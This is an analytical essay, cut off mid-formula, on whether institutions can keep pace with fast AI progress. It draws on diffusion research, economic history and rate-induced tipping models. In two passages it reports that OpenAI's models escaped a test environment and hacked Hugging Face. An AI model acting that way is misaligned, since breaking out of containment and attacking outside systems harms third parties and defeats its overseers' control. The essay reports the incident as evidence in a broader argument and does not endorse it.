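Kurzweil's more radical answer to the problem of slow human brains is to make them faster. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. If that happened, the speed of human thought would no longer be a fixed limit, and people might be able to follow developments that would bewilder anyone today.

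Kurzweil's own dates pose a difficulty, because they put about sixteen years between human-level AI and the merger. If AI kept improving during that time, people would have to cope without the merger, using ordinary brains and whatever partial aids they had.

People also would not all merge at once, and some might refuse. Suppose half the members of a town council could read a thousand-page planning report in a minute and the other half needed two weeks. The council would have to wait two weeks or vote before half its members understood the plan. Faster members make an institution faster only if it can act without waiting for the slower ones, and a democracy has good reasons to wait for them.

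The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, doubts that merging with machines would keep people useful for long. In chess, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone for a while, but eventually the human added nothing. This is a strong objection to the idea that merged humans will stay competitive, but a weaker one to the idea that they will understand what is going on. A player who studies a game with a chess program may learn why a move works without being able to improve on it, and that understanding might be enough to oversee a machine.

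### Getting used to it

Crawford's mechanisms are mostly about science, news and supply chains. But he was answering Toffler, who expected rapid change to disorient most people and so make them less able to deal with it rationally. Better supply chains would not help much with that disorientation.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman expects technological progress to keep accelerating and people to remain "capable of adapting to almost anything". In passages that Zvi quotes, Altman says that wonders become routine and then expected, and that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He cites how people moved into new jobs after the industrial revolution.

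Zvi answers that people have got used to AI largely by ignoring most of what it can do, while taking a few easy benefits and carrying on with their day. If so, their calm is little evidence of how they will manage once the ignored abilities start to affect them.

He also objects that adaptation has limits. Nobody can adapt to something that kills them or takes away what they need to live. And when machines took over old jobs, people could move to work that machines did badly. If AI became better at every new job too, people could move only to work that is valued because a human does it. This objection applies to Altman, who expects superintelligence, but not to every optimist about adaptation.

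Altman does not expect adaptation to solve everything. His plan starts with alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people really want over the long term. He then wants to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and relies on society's ability to learn from its mistakes. His reliance on gradual adaptation therefore assumes that alignment, one of the hardest parts of the problem, has already succeeded.

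Lanier worries instead that people may adapt too easily. When people and computers work together, he says, the people are more flexible, so they do most of the adjusting. Callers simplify their questions for an airline's automated phone line, borrowers arrange their finances to please a crude credit-scoring program, and schools teach what a machine can mark. These people are all coping, in the sense that they get by, but a society that is very good at this kind of adjustment might accept changes it should have refused.

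### Two announcements that the singularity has begun

In July 2026, Altman told the podcaster Ti Morse, "we are now, like, in the singularity" (*How to Start a Startup*, 2026). He saw no single tipping point but called the present a decisive period in which the curve could still go either way, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. That is hard to reconcile with his confidence in society's ability to adapt. If choices made now will decide the direction of AI, people may have less chance to correct mistakes later, however gradual the change feels.

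Altman spoke days after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company concluded that security and safety "must keep pace" with the models' abilities, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The incident suggests that OpenAI had not yet achieved this aim.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the hack didn't show that the singularity had arrived, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson thinks a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. Altman thinks it can begin while people are still in control and daily life looks normal. By Altman's definition, almost any new ability could count as a sign that the singularity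 has begun, and it could have begun whether or not people are coping.

Clark made a similar announcement in October 2026, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, but his account was less comforting. He described the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He said there was now convincing evidence that it had begun, and that it would feel "confusing and disorienting" and bring great wealth and perhaps great danger. He also warned that there was only a "small number of years" to act, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026).

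Altman and Clark therefore agree mostly about the speed of AI progress. Both have seen that progress from the inside, so their opinion of it deserves some weight, though both also help run companies that sell AI. On whether society can keep up, Altman relies on people's record of adapting, while Clark thinks governments need to prepare in advance.

### A growing capacity can still fall behind

A society can become much better at responding to new hazards and still fall behind. Suppose a safety agency needs four years to deal with a new hazard, and a new hazard appears every eight years. Better tools halve the time the agency needs every twenty years, but the interval between hazards halves every ten years.

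| | Time to deal with one hazard | Interval between hazards |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 years | 8 years |
| After 20 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| After 40 years | 1 year | 6 months |

After forty years the agency works four times as fast as it did at the start and better than it ever has, but hazards arrive twice as fast as it can deal with them. If the time it needs had halved every ten years, as the time available did, it would always have had twice as much time as it needed.

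Crawford's supporters can reasonably reply that a richer society can also set up more agencies. Two agencies working side by side would keep up after forty years, at least if the hazards were unrelated and did not all need the same parliament's attention. The supporters can also argue that the two rates will tend to stay close, because invention and coping use many of the same inputs. Scientists who develop a new chemical use the same instruments as scientists who test it for safety, and a computer that designs a product can also look for its faults.

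Anthropic's experience gives this view some support. Clark told an audience in Bangkok that the company's researchers write almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026) describes how the company has also put more effort into tools for testing that code and ways for people to follow what its AI agents are doing. Staff have moved from writing code to checking it. So a large increase in output led to an increase in the ability to check it within a few months.

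The same account also suggests where this might fail. Clark says that humans often slow the AI systems down, and that one of Anthropic's largest tasks is to work out how people can get out of the way. It is debatable whether people are still the ones coping when AI does the checking. Anthropic is also an unusually favourable case, since it has the newest models, expert staff and a strong financial reason to reorganise quickly. Clark thinks much of the rest of the world is in denial about what even current systems can do. He adds that slowing AI down to give people more time would probably be good if it could happen in an orderly way, which suggests he doesn't expect adaptation to keep up on its own.

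The same engineers and computers can be used to invent products or to find dangers in them, but that doesn't ensure that people divide them sensibly between the two jobs. Inventing products usually earns more money. A company that invents a popular product keeps much of the profit, while a company that discovers a danger in everybody's products may earn very little from the discovery.

### Invention needs one success, but agreement needs many

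The most serious problem for Crawford's view is that a response often needs many groups to agree, whereas an invention needs only one group to succeed. He says least about how groups reach agreement, and faster communication helps with that less than one might expect.

Suppose ten laboratories are independently trying to invent the same thing, and each would take ten years on average. Each has the same chance of success in any given month, however long it has been trying. The average wait until one succeeds is 10 ÷ 10, or one year. Now suppose ten governments must all approve a ban on the invention, and each takes ten years on average under the same assumptions. The average wait until the last one approves it is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 29 years.

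If better technology made every laboratory and every government twice as fast, the invention would take six months and the ban nearly fifteen years, so the ban would still take 29 times as long. Adding participants widens the gap. With twenty laboratories and twenty governments at the original speeds, the average wait for the invention falls to six months, while the wait for the ban rises to 36 years. More researchers can therefore speed up invention while more interested parties slow down the response.

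Real governments influence one another's decisions. They copy each other's laws, which shortens the wait, but each may also hold back for fear of giving rivals an advantage, which lengthens it.

The best reply, and probably the strongest form of Crawford's argument, is that many responses need no general agreement. One company can develop a vaccine or a cheap substitute for a dangerous chemical, and people can use it without waiting for a treaty. The problem is then one of invention rather than agreement, and invention gets easier as technology improves. The argument works best when people can protect themselves individually and worst when a single holdout can endanger everyone else.

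People can also change how they reach agreement. If six of the ten governments were enough to approve the ban, the average wait would fall from 29 years to about eight and a half, without any government working faster. Under the old rule, though, all ten would first have to agree to the change. Better voting rules, or an agency with standing authority to act in an emergency, would also be innovations, but better laboratories don't automatically produce them.

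## The view that technology changes society only as fast as it is taken up

Crawford and the writers who expect a break both picture technology changing first and society responding afterwards. A third group thinks a new technology changes a society very little until people use it, and that learning to use it is already a large part of adapting to it. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program and its doctors never open it, the hospital has nothing new to adapt to.

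The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, not that it will be unimportant or predictable.

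Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction does not depend on AI research slowing down. Many readers warmed to their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might have misunderstood it, because AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities kept improving rapidly. Fast progress in the laboratory therefore does not refute the prediction, which has to be tested against evidence of how people use AI.

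### From a method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path from laboratory to society into four stages, and think something limits the speed of each. Legal work illustrates this.

**Invention** produces a new method, such as language models that can pass a bar exam. Narayanan's slides from a World Bank conference list herding, where researchers crowd into the same few ideas, as one limit on invention. He also thinks that models have learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn from being used, which is slow. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

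**Innovation** turns the method into a product, such as a research tool for lawyers. Lawyers' work differs from answering exam questions, so a good exam score is weak evidence that the tool will help them. The tool also has to be reliable, because if one citation in fifty is invented, the lawyer still has to check all fifty.

In early adoption, individual lawyers try the tool and learn when to trust it. This happens only as fast as people can learn, which is slower where mistakes are dangerous.

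**Adaptation** is the stage at which organisations and rules change. A firm that bills by the hour may need a new way to charge for work that now takes minutes, and courts may need new rules on who is liable for a machine's errors. These changes are the least predictable part of the process because they often require many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

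Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, covers the last two stages. If inventing and building a tool takes two years and diffusion takes fifteen, an AI system that did the inventing and building in a week would shorten the whole process by less than an eighth. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think most limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, where a better design cannot remove them.

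Narayanan had not shortened his estimate by 2026. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI will take decades, not months or years, to become useful across the economy because so many things have to go right first (Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*). The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion that summer. He accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects them to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

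AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between capability and full automation. In a 2023 survey, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difference to deployment, which only full automation requires. But these forecasts are unstable. The date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in a survey taken the year before, and rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

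### The electric factory

Narayanan's historical model is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little.

Thomas Edison opened a generating station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. A typical factory had one large steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran down from the shaft to the machines. The shaft determined the factory's layout. Machines that needed a lot of power stood near the engine, and owners built upwards to keep the shafts short. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

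At first, many factory owners who switched to electricity just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, which made the shafts unnecessary. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a foreman could stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest.

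But all this required a different building, and engineers who knew how to design one. An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to scrap them. The first industries to switch were mostly growing ones that were building new plants anyway. Electric motors supplied just over half of factory power by the early 1920s, about four decades after Edison's station opened, and productivity surged only then. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the increase.

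A good technology can take decades to spread if people adopt it only when they replace what they already have. Suppose factories last forty years, the same number come up for replacement each year, and owners electrify fully only when they rebuild. After twenty years, only half the factories would be fully electrified, even if the motors were perfect on the first day.

The same calculation shows why David's forty years should not be applied to AI. The delay depends on how long the old equipment lasts, and an office can run an AI tool on the computers it already has. It mostly has to replace contracts, job descriptions and habits. If firms reorganised these every six years, half would have changed after three. Some arrangements last far longer, especially where the law fixes them, so the delay will probably vary widely between industries.

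Electrification is also only one case. The economist Paul Krugman calls it a good example but thinks two others deserve equal weight: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and the boom that computers eventually brought in the 1990s, which faded disappointingly early. If he is right, productivity figures are an unreliable guide to how far a technology has spread, because they can rise without a new technology and stall while one is still spreading.

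### Lags have shortened, but depth of use varies

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured the uptake of fifteen technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. They recorded how much each country used a technology, such as how much electricity it generated, and not just whether anyone there had it. When two countries' curves of use over time have a similar shape but one starts later, the horizontal distance between them is the delay in adoption. A lower curve means the country uses the technology less, even after it has arrived.

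On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was more than a century for steam and motor ships, and less than two decades for personal computers, mobile phones and the internet. Some of this shortening may be an artifact of the data, which end in 2003 and so can't include a long delay for something invented in the 1980s. But these recent technologies had reached most of the world by 2003, so most of the shortening is probably real.

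In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology but falling further behind in how intensively they use it. A country can get its first mobile phones soon after other countries do and still have few of them per person for a long time.

These results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They undermine any general rule that new technology takes half a century to arrive, but they confirm that thorough use can lag even when the technology arrives quickly.

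### How many people use AI, and for how much of their work

By the simplest measure, AI has spread very quickly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that 39.4 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. That was nearly double the adoption rate of the personal computer three years after its introduction. Other surveys, some of them collected in The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026), measured use at work and found lower rates.

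| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, 2024 | US adults aged 18 to 64, nationally representative | Having used generative AI | 39.4% |
| Pew, late 2025 | US workers | Doing at least some of their work with AI | 21%, up from 16% a year earlier |
| Gallup, last quarter of 2025 | Employees | That their workplace had integrated AI | 38%, almost unchanged from the previous quarter |
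| National Bureau of Economic Research, reported in February 2026 | Firms | No effect of AI on productivity or employment | 80% |

The shares in the table count people or firms, not the amount of work they do with AI. Bick and colleagues also estimated that people use AI in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours, and Narayanan repeats this estimate in his slides. In an office of a hundred people who each work forty hours a week, that is 20 to 140 of the 4,000 hours. Narayanan puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is what would follow if AI made people a quarter more productive during those hours.

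That estimate is about two years old, its upper end is seven times its lower end, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to how much work people do with AI at the end of 2026. It is still good evidence that the number of users can be a very misleading measure of the amount of use. Sam Altman, who has every reason to want faster uptake, said in February 2026 that the economy's absorption of AI looked "sort of surprisingly slow" given what was possible. Lee Vinsel (2026) said in a talk that November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, that the way people were taking up AI was so normal that it was boring.

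Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why uptake feels faster than it is. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s waited for computers to get cheaper, practised at work or at a friend's house, and then found few websites to visit. By the time there was much to do online, they had learned how to use it. A new AI feature reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, and they each have to decide straight away whether to use it, though they usually decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the sense of speed as an illusion, but now think the loss of that waiting period has put real pressure on people.

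Rapid uptake would not prove that people were adapting, either. A law firm can give every junior lawyer an AI tool without having decided who will check its citations. Narayanan's slides list "hasty adoption" as a danger for governments, so he evidently accepts that use can outpace adaptation. This weakens the idea that uptake and adaptation are nearly the same process. Even when uptake is slow, people may not use the extra time to adapt.

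### Friction, and whether AI can reduce it

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a more general argument of this kind in 1998, when Hanson invited him to comment on Vinge's idea. Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, took up his comment in the mailing list discussion that followed. Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term is the part of an equation that stands for friction. He explained that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any small group that tried to race ahead of everyone else.

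This is true as mathematics, but only if the friction is of the right kind. Let x be the level of technology, and suppose that it grows at the rate x², which would take it to infinity in a finite time. Now subtract some friction that rises in proportion to x:

dx/dt = x² − kx

If x starts out greater than k, the first term is larger and the gap keeps growing, so technology still goes to infinity in a finite time. If the friction is cx³ instead, it eventually matches the first term, and growth stops when x reaches 1/c. Friction therefore prevents a runaway only if it rises fast enough as technology advances. Benford gave no reason to expect it to.

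Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form the resistance would take. He wrote that there might be problems nobody had guessed, but that some supposedly immovable barriers might turn out to be misconceptions.

Human attention is a plausible source of the stronger kind of friction, because people have only so many hours to learn new tools, however many tools there are. But this limit matters less if people no longer need to learn the tools. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas a capable AI agent might install itself, study how an office works, connect to its software and train the staff, or do the work without them.

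Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives a small example of how quickly such a barrier can fall. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then automated the choice of when to think, and use rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite the original figure as evidence of slow diffusion, but the later rise shows that a better product can remove an adoption barrier for a great many people without their having to learn anything.

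According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has accepted a test like this and would change his view if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The test is fair because such an assistant would have to handle messy real tasks without help from specialists. It would also have to be reliable enough for ordinary people to depend on, so launching one would not be enough.

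Some barriers would remain even if AI assistants were perfect. Doctors face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices, and a more capable agent would not remove these. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the slow part of a job is often one that AI does not touch, because earlier technology has already sped up much of the rest. Their strongest recent example is programming, which has very few regulatory barriers. In June 2026 they argued, as quoted by Willison, that even there the evidence was enough to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of capability.

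Competition could weaken some of these barriers. In David's account, established factory owners delayed, but firms building new plants did not have to. A new company could likewise organise itself around AI agents from the start, and older companies would then have to change or lose customers. The new company would still need customers, capital and permission to operate, so this would probably take years. But the pace would depend on how fast such companies grew rather than on how fast the old ones learned.

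### AI research does not wait for customers

AI companies are unusual in being among the most eager users of their own technology. Their engineers can use a new system before it launches and before any hospital or court has agreed to adopt it. If AI systems can improve AI systems inside a laboratory, capabilities might rise very far before the public has taken up the previous generation.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. According to the summary of their argument in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, each advance depends on what happened when people used the last one. If so, research cannot get far ahead of adoption. The obvious weakness, which the same article raises, is that more capable AI may need less feedback from the real world, just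 as an experienced surgeon needs fewer supervised operations than a student to learn a new technique. In software and mathematics, feedback also need not come from customers, because a computer can check much of the work.

An August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, included in *At a glance*, the list of their essays, offers early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research on AI. Two cases are few, and at the present rate of progress the finding could be out of date within months. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit, in a note to their guide, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

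AI's effect on science more widely could be just as important. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether AI will be a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most people had one. The dynamo led to further inventions and reorganised whole industries. The microscope mattered mainly because it helped scientists make discoveries, and a few thousand users were enough for that. If AI is like a microscope, the share of workers who use it will be a poor measure of its effect on the rate of invention. But new drugs and machines would still have to go through product design, testing and adoption, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would apply to most of the results.

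### Effects on people who never adopted anything

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. This is largely true of productivity, employment, schooling and medical care, where an organisation has to use AI before much can change. Lanier doubts that technology's impact grows as fast as the technology itself, and his doubt is most convincing for effects of the same kind.

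The view is less true even of some ordinary effects. People can use AI companions on their phones without any hospital or employer having to reorganise, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the popularity of these companions surprised most observers. Expectations about a technology can also have effects before anyone adopts it. In January 2026 an index of North American software companies fell 15 per cent, its worst month in seventeen years, because investors feared that AI would replace software. And when an organisation adopts a technology, the change may affect people who don't use it, such as the bank customer who lost his branch although he had never used the app.

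Slow change can also be very large. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but that AI might still alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Slow diffusion gives people more chances to notice and correct mistakes, but it doesn't determine the eventual outcome.

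Attacks are the clearest exception. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, before OpenAI had deployed them, and Hugging Face's own use of AI played no part. A criminal who uses AI to find security flaws does not need his victims to adopt it either. The danger from an attack depends on the most capable attacker, unlike AI's effect on productivity, which depends on what a typical firm does. If 999 out of 1,000 criminal groups never learn to use AI well, the remaining one can still shut down a hospital.

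Slow adoption could then make the hospital easier to attack, even if it avoided AI for sensible reasons, such as the risk of wrong diagnoses. If attackers use AI to find flaws in its computers within hours, while its own staff still check for them by hand every few months, the attackers could have months to exploit a flaw before the staff find it.

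## When a gap in speed becomes a sharp break

A growing gap leads to a sharp break only if something changes when the gap reaches a certain size, as in the overloaded court whose evidence expired after five years. Engineers, climate scientists and biologists have used mathematical models of systems that track a moving target to work out fairly precisely what that change might be. They did not fit these models to a whole society's response to technology, so the results show only what could happen and what people would need to measure.

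### How much changes during a fixed response time

Suppose a government needs 36 months to respond to a new technology, and the technology's capability doubles every twelve months. When the response takes effect, the capability has doubled three times and is eight times as large as when the work began. If it doubles every six months, it is 64 times as large, and if it doubles every four months, 512 times. In general:

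growth during the response = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

How much a technology grows before a government responds depends only on the ratio of the response time to the doubling time. To keep that growth the same as the doubling time shrinks, the government has to shorten its response time in proportion.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 36-month response | Response time that keeps growth to eightfold |
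|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8-fold | 36 months |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 18 months |
| 4 months | 512-fold | 12 months |

This gap in speed is not yet a sharp break. If the doubling time stays at six months, every response that takes three years arrives after the same 64-fold growth. Some responses also work equally well however much the technology has grown. For example, a rule that companies must report accidents still works when their products are 500 times as powerful.

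Other responses have a limited margin. Engineers might, for example, design an encryption system to withstand 100 times the computing power that attackers have when the work starts, and take 36 months to put it into use. The system will be secure on arrival if computing power doubles every twelve or six months, but insecure if it doubles every four. Because the margin is fixed at 100, even a smooth shortening of the doubling time will take the system from secure to insecure, with no stage in between, once the doubling time falls below about 5.4 months.

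Fast growth magnifies forecasting errors, which weakens the obvious remedy of designing for the technology expected in three years' time. If designers expect capability to double every twelve months and it doubles every ten, it grows about twelvefold over the three years instead of eightfold, so they have underestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If they expect it to double every four months and it doubles every three and a third, the same percentage error, they have underestimated it by a factor of about 3.5.

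The same expression limits anyone who has to keep correcting something they see with a delay. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, analysed how people balance a stick upright on one hand. A small tilt grows by itself, faster in a short stick than in a long one, and people need about 0.3 seconds to see it and move their hand. Leong and Doyle proved that in the worst case the balancer amplifies errors in what they see by at least e^(τp), where τ is the delay and p is the rate at which the tilt grows. This is the same as 2^(response time ÷ doubling time). Their formula gives a factor of about 2.6 for a 1.5-metre stick and about 6.7 for one a quarter as long.

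Better decisions cannot overcome this limit, which holds for every strategy the theorem covers. A shorter delay helps, and so does watching the right point. People who look at a point low on the stick find it much harder to balance, and Leong and Doyle conclude that looking too low can do more harm than shortening the stick. A regulator who follows a convenient but poor indicator might have similar trouble.

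The theorem assumes that something grows when left alone and that a controller corrects it roughly in proportion to the errors. An epidemic fits the first assumption fairly well, but technology as a whole does not, since nobody is trying to hold it at a fixed point. The amplification also rises smoothly as the stick gets shorter. The stick falls when it needs a larger correction than the hand can make, which is the same kind of limit as the encryption system's margin.

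### Systems that fail above a critical rate

A waiter carries a ball in a shallow bowl. If he walks slowly, the ball stays near the bottom and trails slightly behind. If he sets off too fast, the rim passes under the ball and it drops out, even though the bowl hasn't tilted or changed shape. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-induced tipping. They distinguish it from tipping at a critical level, as when the waiter tilts the bowl too far, and from tipping caused by random shocks, as when someone bumps into him.

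In their simplest model, the lag settles at a level proportional to the speed of change. Say a hospital closes a tenth of the distance between its procedures and best practice each month, and best practice moves one step a month. The lag settles at ten steps, because a tenth of ten steps is one step a month. If best practice moves twice as fast, the lag settles at twenty steps. The hospital gives worse care, but there is no sharp break because the lag stops growing.

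A break requires a largest lag from which the hospital can recover. Perhaps its staff can no longer learn the new procedures once they are fifteen steps behind, because they have missed too many of the techniques on which those procedures build. Then:

critical rate = rate of recovery × largest recoverable lag

In this case the critical speed is a tenth of fifteen, or 1.5 steps a month. At 1.4 steps a month, the hospital stays fourteen steps behind and keeps adapting. At 1.6, its lag grows toward sixteen steps, but once the lag passes fifteen, the hospital stops catching up.

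In many systems the pull back towards safety also weakens as the lag grows. Ashwin and colleagues capture this with an equation that, after a change of variable, reads:

dy/dt = y² − m + r

Here y is the system's position relative to the conditions it has to follow, r is the speed at which those conditions move, and m is the system's ability to follow them. If m = 1 and the conditions stand still (r = 0), the system rests at y = −1. It could also balance at y = +1, but that balance is unstable. From just below +1 the system moves back to −1, and from just above it moves away faster and faster.

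With r = 0.9, the right-hand side becomes y² − 0.1. The system now rests near −0.32, because 0.32 squared is about 0.1, and the hilltop has moved in to +0.32. With r = 1.1, the right-hand side is y² + 0.1, which is always positive, so there is no resting point and y rises without limit from any starting position. The critical rate is exactly m.

| Speed of change, r | Resting point | Hilltop | Distance between them |
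|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | none | none | none |

The last column shows the largest sudden shock the system can survive. At r = 0.9 the system still keeps up, but a shock of 0.7 pushes it over the hilltop. The same shock would be harmless if conditions were not changing. Faster change can therefore cause a failure well below the critical rate if an ordinary shock hits at the same time.

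The failure can also be slow to show. A system that starts at −1 with r = 1.1 takes about nine units of time to reach infinity, by which point the equation has stopped describing anything real. It spends more than six of those units between −0.5 and 0.5, close to where a system that was keeping up might rest, and less than one unit beyond +1. For most of that time an observer would see only a slow drift. A very small difference in pace can also determine whether a system tips. In a simple model of the Earth's temperature, Ashwin and colleagues found that the planet recovered when a parameter that sets the pace of change was 0.18 a year and tipped when it was 0.19.

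The break may come with some warning, because the system recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly as r approaches m. At r = 0.9, recovery takes about three times as long as at r = 0. Ashwin and colleagues expect such signs to be useful when the speed of change is steady, but are less confident about more complicated cases.

How long the fast change lasts also matters. Suppose conditions shift by a total distance L, starting slowly, moving fastest in the middle, and then levelling off. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) gives an exact critical value for this kind of shift. The same method shows that, with m = 1 and L greater than 2, the system avoids tipping at any peak speed up to L ÷ (L − 2). For a shift of 3, that limit is 3, three times the critical rate for change that never stops. For a shift of 10, it is 1.25. A shift of less than 2 never tips the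 system, because even an instant jump would leave it on the safe side of the hilltop. A short burst of very fast AI progress, like the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, might therefore do less damage than a longer period of slower progress.

All these results assume that m is fixed, but optimists reply that m grows. Suppose m is always one unit larger than r. The equation is then y² − 1 at every speed, and the system always rests at −1. More generally, the system has a resting point whenever m is larger than r. This is a precise form of Crawford's view that people can cope with any speed of change as long as their ability to follow it stays ahead. The equation does not determine whether it will, because the modeller chooses m.

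The model shows that a good record can be misleading. In one example, m starts at 4 and doubles every fifteen years, while r starts at 1 and doubles every ten. We assume the system settles quickly enough that we can describe it by its resting point.

| Year | Ability to follow, m | Speed of change, r | m − r | m ÷ r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
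| 45 | 32 | 22.6 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 1 |

For 45 years the surplus of ability over speed grows, and the system can survive larger and larger shocks. Over the next fifteen years the surplus disappears. Someone looking at the record in year 45 could truthfully report that society had never coped better, but would be wrong to expect this to continue. Someone tracking the ratio in the last column would have had a warning, because it falls the whole time. We can't tell from Crawford's historical comparisons whether a growing surplus will last or is about to vanish.

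The nearest thing to a social example is England's narrow escape from a blackout after a football semi-final in 1990, which Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*. The grid's managers had prepared for high demand when the match ended, but they had not expected extra time and penalties, and demand then rose so quickly that controllers had too little time to react. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the problem was the speed of the rise rather than its peak. This is plausible, but they describe the event in a few sentences and did not fit their model to that night's data.

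Their model of a power grid also shows that reversing a change fast enough can rescue a system that would otherwise have failed. In other cases, a system that has adjusted to new conditions may be unable to adjust back quickly, so a fast reversal causes the collapse it was meant to prevent. For example, a city that had closed its bank branches because everyone used an app could not safely ban the app overnight.

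Ritchie and colleagues call their models relatively simple and say quantitative predictions would need more realistic ones. Ashwin and colleagues mention economics and social science only as fields where the idea might be useful. Rate-induced tipping is therefore good evidence that smooth change can cause abrupt failure without passing any dangerous level, but to show that a particular institution has a critical rate, someone would have to find the lag from which it cannot recover.

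### Populations that chase a moving optimum

Evolutionary biologists have come closer to measuring such limits. Great tits do best if they lay their eggs in time for the spring peak in caterpillars. As the climate warms, the caterpillars appear earlier, so the best laying date keeps getting earlier too. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modelled how populations evolve to follow a shifting optimum like this in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed the model in 1995. Kopp and Matuszewski explain it in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (2013).

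At first the population is well adapted, so there is little pressure to change and it falls behind. As it falls further behind, birds that lay early have a larger advantage, and the population evolves faster. Eventually it evolves exactly as fast as the optimum moves, at a constant distance behind it. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives Lynch and Lande's formula for that distance:

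lag = k × V_S ÷ V_G

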